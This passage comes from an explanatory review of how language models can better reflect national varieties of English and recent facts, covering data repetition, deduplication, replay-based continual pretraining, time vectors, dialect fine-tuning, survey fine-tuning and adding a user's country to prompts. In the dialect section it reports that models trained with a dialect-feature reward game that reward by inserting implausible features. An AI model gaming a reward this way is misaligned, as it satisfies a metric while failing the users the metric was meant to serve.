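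Those models repeated their entire corpus, whereas in the Nigerian example 95% of the text comes from elsewhere, which should allow more repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce kind of text, such as Swahili or mathematics, with plentiful general text. The best number of passes through the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) reports a lower limit in experiments where the scarce text made up 80% of the training data. For a model with 520 million parameters, eight passes through mathematical text gave a much lower loss than sixteen and used half as many training tokens.

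Eleven passes are therefore probably tolerable at a 5% share, though all of these models are tiny by current standards and none of the studies repeated text from one English-speaking country. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next did much more harm than spreading the same repeats across the training run, so a developer should spread the Nigerian text throughout the run.

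A small pilot could miss the problem. The shorter run in the table would show the benefit of a 5% share without any harm from repetition, but using the same share in the longer run would repeat the data more often, so the pilot would not have tested the same conditions. *Repetition Mismatch* warns about this error.

Carefully edited collections are far too small to rebalance a training corpus. A developer would have to repeat the million-word Nigerian section of the International Corpus of English roughly 9,000 times to supply 1% of a trillion-token training run.

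The mixture formula also suggests that rebalancing would affect some prompts more than others. If British text rises from 25% to 40% of a corpus that is otherwise American, a program that always picks the most likely word will still write "color" when the prompt doesn't indicate a place, but a weaker clue will be enough to make it write "colour". At 25%, a word in the prompt has to be more than three times as common in British text as in American text to have this effect, and at 40% only more than one and a half times. A user in Leeds who types "at the weekend" might notice an improvement that a test with neutral prompts would not detect.

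If Bladon and Bent are right that post-training creates geopolitical preferences, adding more web pages from a country to the pretraining corpus would not remove them, because the model acquires them later.

### Filters and duplicates

The audits suggest several changes to filtering. Developers could apply language filters to paragraphs instead of whole pages, so that a page in both English and Chinese keeps its English text, or add Nigerian and Indian pages to the reference collections of quality classifiers. These changes are sensible but have not been tested on trained models. Changing any single filter would probably help only a little, because the filters removed far less text than the crawl had already missed.

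One remedy for the excess of old text is to delete repeated pages across all snapshots, so that a page from 2013 counts once instead of dozens of times. FineWeb's developers tried this, and it made their models worse. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, recount that the remaining text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages than the deleted text. Pages that survive for many years are presumably better than average, so removing their extra copies gives more weight to the rest.

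Deleting near-copies can also discard the newest information. *TiC-LM* points out that an updated page may differ from its older version in only a few key facts, so the update could be deleted as a near-copy. Developers could avoid this by keeping the newest copy of each page, and could still give long-lived pages more weight to preserve quality, a combination worth testing.

### Adding new text without losing the old

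Even a balanced corpus goes out of date. Retraining from scratch every year would fix this but would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to continue training existing models on new text. The main danger is forgetting, in which training on the new text damages what the model learned from the old.

Researchers at the University of Washington and Apple built *TiC-LM* to study updating a model over a long period. They sorted 2.9 trillion tokens of English web text into 114 monthly snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models on them one month at a time. Their main models had 3 billion parameters. In the longer version of the experiment, a model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on about 2.9 billion from each of the other 113, for a total of 440 billion.

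The most successful method used replay, which mixes older text into each update. If B is the number of tokens for an update and t is the number of snapshots so far, the rule was

tokens from the newest snapshot = B / 2

tokens from each earlier snapshot = B / (2 × (t − 1))

In the final month, half the token budget, about 1.5 billion tokens, came from July 2024, and the other half came from the 113 earlier snapshots, at about 13 million tokens each. The researchers also tried giving every snapshot an equal share, but by July 2024 this left only about 26 million tokens for new text, and the models learned recent months poorly.

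They compared these models with seven models retrained from scratch, roughly one every two years. The table shows how much higher each method's loss was than that of the model retrained in July 2024, so lower is better and a negative number means the method beat that model. Except in the second row, the scores are for text from about the same date as the model being tested. The third column shows results with an added schedule that makes the adjustments to the model smaller over the years.

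| Test text | New text only | Half replay | Half replay, smaller adjustments | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Answers about mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Answers about programming (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
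| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.057 |

Without replay, the models were best at predicting new web pages but forgot much of what they had learned from old ones. Using old pages for half of the training data removed nearly all the forgetting. Combined with smaller adjustments, this method matched models retrained every two years on predicting old pages and beat them on current ones, partly because monthly updates kept its models more recent.

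Replay also helped with mathematics and NumPy, an established library for numerical programming. It hurt with Stack Overflow and PyTorch, a machine-learning library that appeared in 2016. A third of the snapshots predate PyTorch or come from its first year, so replaying them spends training time on text that can hardly mention it. A single replay rate for a whole corpus is therefore a compromise. Tax rules and office-holders may be more like PyTorch than mathematics in this respect, though the benchmark did not test them separately.

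The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, about 2.6 times as many as the model that went through all the updates. But the last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually trained model, so a developer who needs only the latest model would save no computation by training continually. When the continually trained models were also limited to 220 billion tokens, replay left a gap of about 0.025 on older web pages.

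The experiment also supports the earlier finding that snapshots contain many old copies. Even without replay, models did best on some months' Wikipedia articles only after training on snapshots collected years later. Models trained only on new text forgot little about Wikipedia facts that had not changed, presumably because new snapshots repeated them. Developers may therefore need less deliberate replay for common knowledge than for the style and layout of old web pages.

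*TiC-LM* measured almost everything by loss, on models without post-training. The researchers wanted to test whether the models answered questions correctly, but found the results too noisy. They suggest adding dates to the training documents, but did not try it.

### Updating released models

Öncel and colleagues continued the pretraining of six released models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used educational pages from snapshots collected after each model's cutoff, up to June 2025. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news from before and after the cutoff.

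Average scores on questions about events after the cutoff rose for five of the six models, with an average gain of 0.043 across all six on a scale of 0 to 1. Scores on questions about earlier events also rose, by 0.027. The researchers attribute this second gain to old pages in the new snapshots, which act as unplanned replay. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in these snapshots were new to Common Crawl.

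Averaged over the six models, accuracy on true-or-false questions rose by 4.6 points for events after the cutoff and by 5.4 points for events before it. An update that mainly taught new facts should have helped more with the later events, so much of this gain may come from the models getting better at that type of question. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of new knowledge, because the average gain was 4.1 points for events after the cutoff and only 0.5 for events before it.

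A further check points to a general improvement. Öncel and colleagues wrote questions from pages published after the last training snapshot, which the models could not have seen in any form. Scores still rose by 0.028 on average, about two thirds of the gain on the main set of later questions. Recent background knowledge could account for some of that rise, since someone who followed the news until June can often guess what happened in July. The figures may also be slightly too high because the researchers trained each model at several learning rates and reported the best result.

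The average gains also conceal many lost answers. On true-or-false questions about later events, OLMo 2 7B corrected 25% of its answers and spoiled 13%. Across 191 combinations of models, settings and tests, the share of answers lost followed the share gained:

lost = 0.60 × gained + 2.5 percentage points

By this formula, a model that gains 20 points loses 14.5, for a net gain of 5.5, and one that gains less than about 6 points ends up worse off. The study treats the losses as forgetting, but some are probably guesses that happened to change, since a model that guessed again at random on every true-or-false question would gain 25 points and lose 25.

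Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, although OLMo 2 lost up to 0.06 on common-sense questions. For two of the three models compared, 6 billion carefully selected tokens worked as well as 40 billion less carefully selected ones. The gains remained after training on example answers. Later training on people's preferences increased them for OLMo 2 and reduced them slightly for Llama 3.1, so a developer should test again after that stage.

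These results suggest that frequent small updates are practical for models of this size. It is unclear how well the results apply to much larger models, because the most heavily trained models in the study tended to gain the least.

### Time vectors

An earlier idea was to update a model by arithmetic. In 2023, Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on text from different years and subtracted the original model's parameters from each copy's:

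time vector for year t = parameters after fine-tuning on year t − original parameters

Subtracting the original model's weights from those of a model fine-tuned on one year's text gives a vector for that year. Adding the average of two years' vectors to the original model gives a model for the time between them, without any training on text from that time. This worked well for identifying a politician's party from a tweet. On tweets from the years between 2015 and 2020, the models fine-tuned on 2015 and 2020 scored about 0.69 and 0.70, the model made from the average of their vectors scored 0.78, and models fine-tuned on the right year scored 0.83. On news text from the years between 2012 and 2016, the gap in perplexity between the 2016 model and models fine-tuned on the right year was much smaller, and averaging closed about a third of it.

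Nylund and colleagues also tried to adapt models to future years. They took a model trained for a task in an old year and added the difference between the vectors for new and old unlabelled text. This often improved results, but so did enlarging the old task vector, which contains no information about the new year. They reported the best of many combinations of weights for each test year, but a developer would need labelled data from that year to pick it. The method is mainly of historical interest now that continued pretraining on recent snapshots is practical.

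### Teaching a model a variety of English

Continued training can also move a model towards a variety of English. Painter and colleagues adapted three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first continued each model's pretraining on 18 national sections of the International Corpus of English, about 20 million tokens in total.

Next they trained one group of models on ordinary example answers and another on answers that the program Multi-VALUE had rewritten by rule in one of the three varieties. In the last stage, they compared three methods of training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation trained the model to favour the rewritten answer over the standard one. The other two methods rewarded the model for its own answers, with 80% of the reward depending on how many dialect features a classifier detected and the rest on whether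 the meaning stayed the same.

The first stage, training on the corpus, lowered Qwen3 8B's score on a set of difficult reasoning problems from 70.0% to 55.9%, though it recovered to at least 73% when the last stage used ordinary example answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed at first, but fell from 45.6% to between 31% and 34% when the last stage used rewards. Adaptation didn't consistently improve understanding. Llama's score for detecting sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British texts was 38.3% before adaptation and between 38% and 39% after it.

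The effect on the models' writing was clearer. For each variety, two people familiar with it compared answers from the adapted Llama model with answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned one. Leaving out ties, they judged the adapted answer more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. The last stage of training visibly changed what the models wrote but hardly moved most of their scores for understanding, a difference that Painter and colleagues call a robustness–generation gap.

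More dialect features did not make the writing more convincing. One of the two reward-based methods produced the most features by the classifier's count, but people choosing among the three methods picked it least often. A model can earn this method's reward by adding any feature on the list, whether or not a speaker would use it in that sentence. One answer in "Indian English" began "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", and a Northern British one referred to "me core values".

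The judges said which answer was more dialectal, not which they would rather receive, and preference matters more to users. Someone in Leeds who is tired of American spellings probably wants "colour" and "fortnight" in otherwise standard English. The study did not measure that preference, which would be easier to meet because a developer could train on ordinary British prose instead of rewriting answers by rule.

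### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Local values are harder to adjust than spelling. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to answer a survey question as members of 63 groups, each defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. The question was how important God is in your life, on a scale of 1 to 10. They compared each model's answers with those of real people in the group by measuring how far the answers would have to move along the scale to match. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if all the answers in one are 1 and all the answers in the other are 10.

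For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five worst groups were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, leaving out religion. The fine-tuning took less than 15 minutes on one processor and reduced the distance for all five groups, by 16.8% on average.

The improvement did not extend to Americans in general. The model's answers moved closer to the survey for six of the 12 other American groups and further away for the other six. The distance for Chinese groups rose by 50.2% on average, and after fine-tuning the five groups with the largest distances were all Chinese. The model probably learned to give higher numbers for every group. That would explain why it moved closer to religious Americans and to Slovaks, whose answers are similar, but further from the Chinese respondents, about half of whom had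 answered 1.

The same treatment made Qwen3 4B worse at answering for four of the five Chinese groups it was meant to help. With only one test question, the study can't show how often fine-tuning moves a bias from one country to another. It does show why a developer should check countries separately, since neither model changed significantly when results were averaged over all the groups outside the training set.

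### Stating the country or the date

The easiest remedy is to put the missing information in the prompt. Asking for British English sharply reduced the number of American answers from most large models, and naming a country often brought out a local fact that a model had learned but did not give by default. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a similar result for values, in which naming a nationality brought the answers of later GPT models closer to survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries.

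Telling a model that the year is 2026 may stop it from treating 2023 as the present, but will not supply a tax rate that changed after its cutoff. The model needs newer training text or a current source for that. Search is the natural choice, but it does not fully solve the problem. According to Öncel and colleagues, other researchers created their news questions and found that models did worse on more recent events even when the models could retrieve articles.

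Chatbot services often have a user's approximate location, so many could add the country to the prompt automatically. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested how adding the country affects responses to requests unrelated to location. They gave five models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and repeated each one for 193 countries. The country appeared either in a short user profile above the request or in the system prompt, which contains the instructions a service gives a model before a conversation.

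With a profile, between 9.3% and 22.3% of answers mentioned the user's country. When told that the user was in Kiribati, Qwen3 8B wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati". With the system prompt, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Using both the profile and the system prompt raised Llama's rate to 31.7%.

Col and Chan describe that last figure as 793 times the rate without a location, which was 0.04%. The ratio overstates the effect. Each answer was assigned one of 193 countries and counted only if it mentioned that country, which an answer written without a location would rarely do. A rate of 0.04% is compatible with about one answer in 13 mentioning some country. The system prompt also told the models to "avoid being generic", which could have encouraged local details. Still, an unwanted reference to the user's country in one answer out of ten would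 be noticeable, and the test would have missed subtler changes in tone or content because it counted only explicit references.

Replacing the country in the profile with "Unknown" raised Llama's rate of unwanted references to between 0.5% and 2.9%, and some answers treated Unknown as a real place. A service that does not know a user's location should therefore leave the field out. Fine-tuning made almost no difference to Llama and increased unwanted references in Qwen.

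The study did not measure the benefits of stating a location, such as giving the right emergency number, so it cannot show whether they outweigh the side effects. A service might get most of the benefit by telling the model to use the location only when the correct answer depends on it, but Col and Chan did not test that instruction.

### Guessing and choosing

A more basic problem with matching a user's presumed variety of English is that the presumption may be wrong or unwelcome. Someone in Lagos may be writing to an American employer, and someone in Leeds may have grown up in Delhi. Even a correct guess can produce a caricature, as the rule-based dialect in *DiaLLM* shows. Painter and colleagues warn that their rewriting rules may introduce stereotypes, and that others could use dialect-sensitive models to infer who someone is.

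They reply that not every speaker needs an answer in their own variety, but all "should have the option". Col and Chan likewise call for users to control how hidden information about them affects answers. Offering a choice avoids the worst cases, because nobody gets dialect without asking for it. But the many people who never open a settings menu will still get the default, which at present is usually American English.

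The objection is also much stronger for style than for facts. Imitating someone's dialect can be insulting, but giving them the emergency number for the country they are in is not. A service could use a known location for facts that depend on it, make spelling and vocabulary a separate setting, and use dialect only for those who request it. When the answer depends on an unknown location, the model can prompt the user for it.
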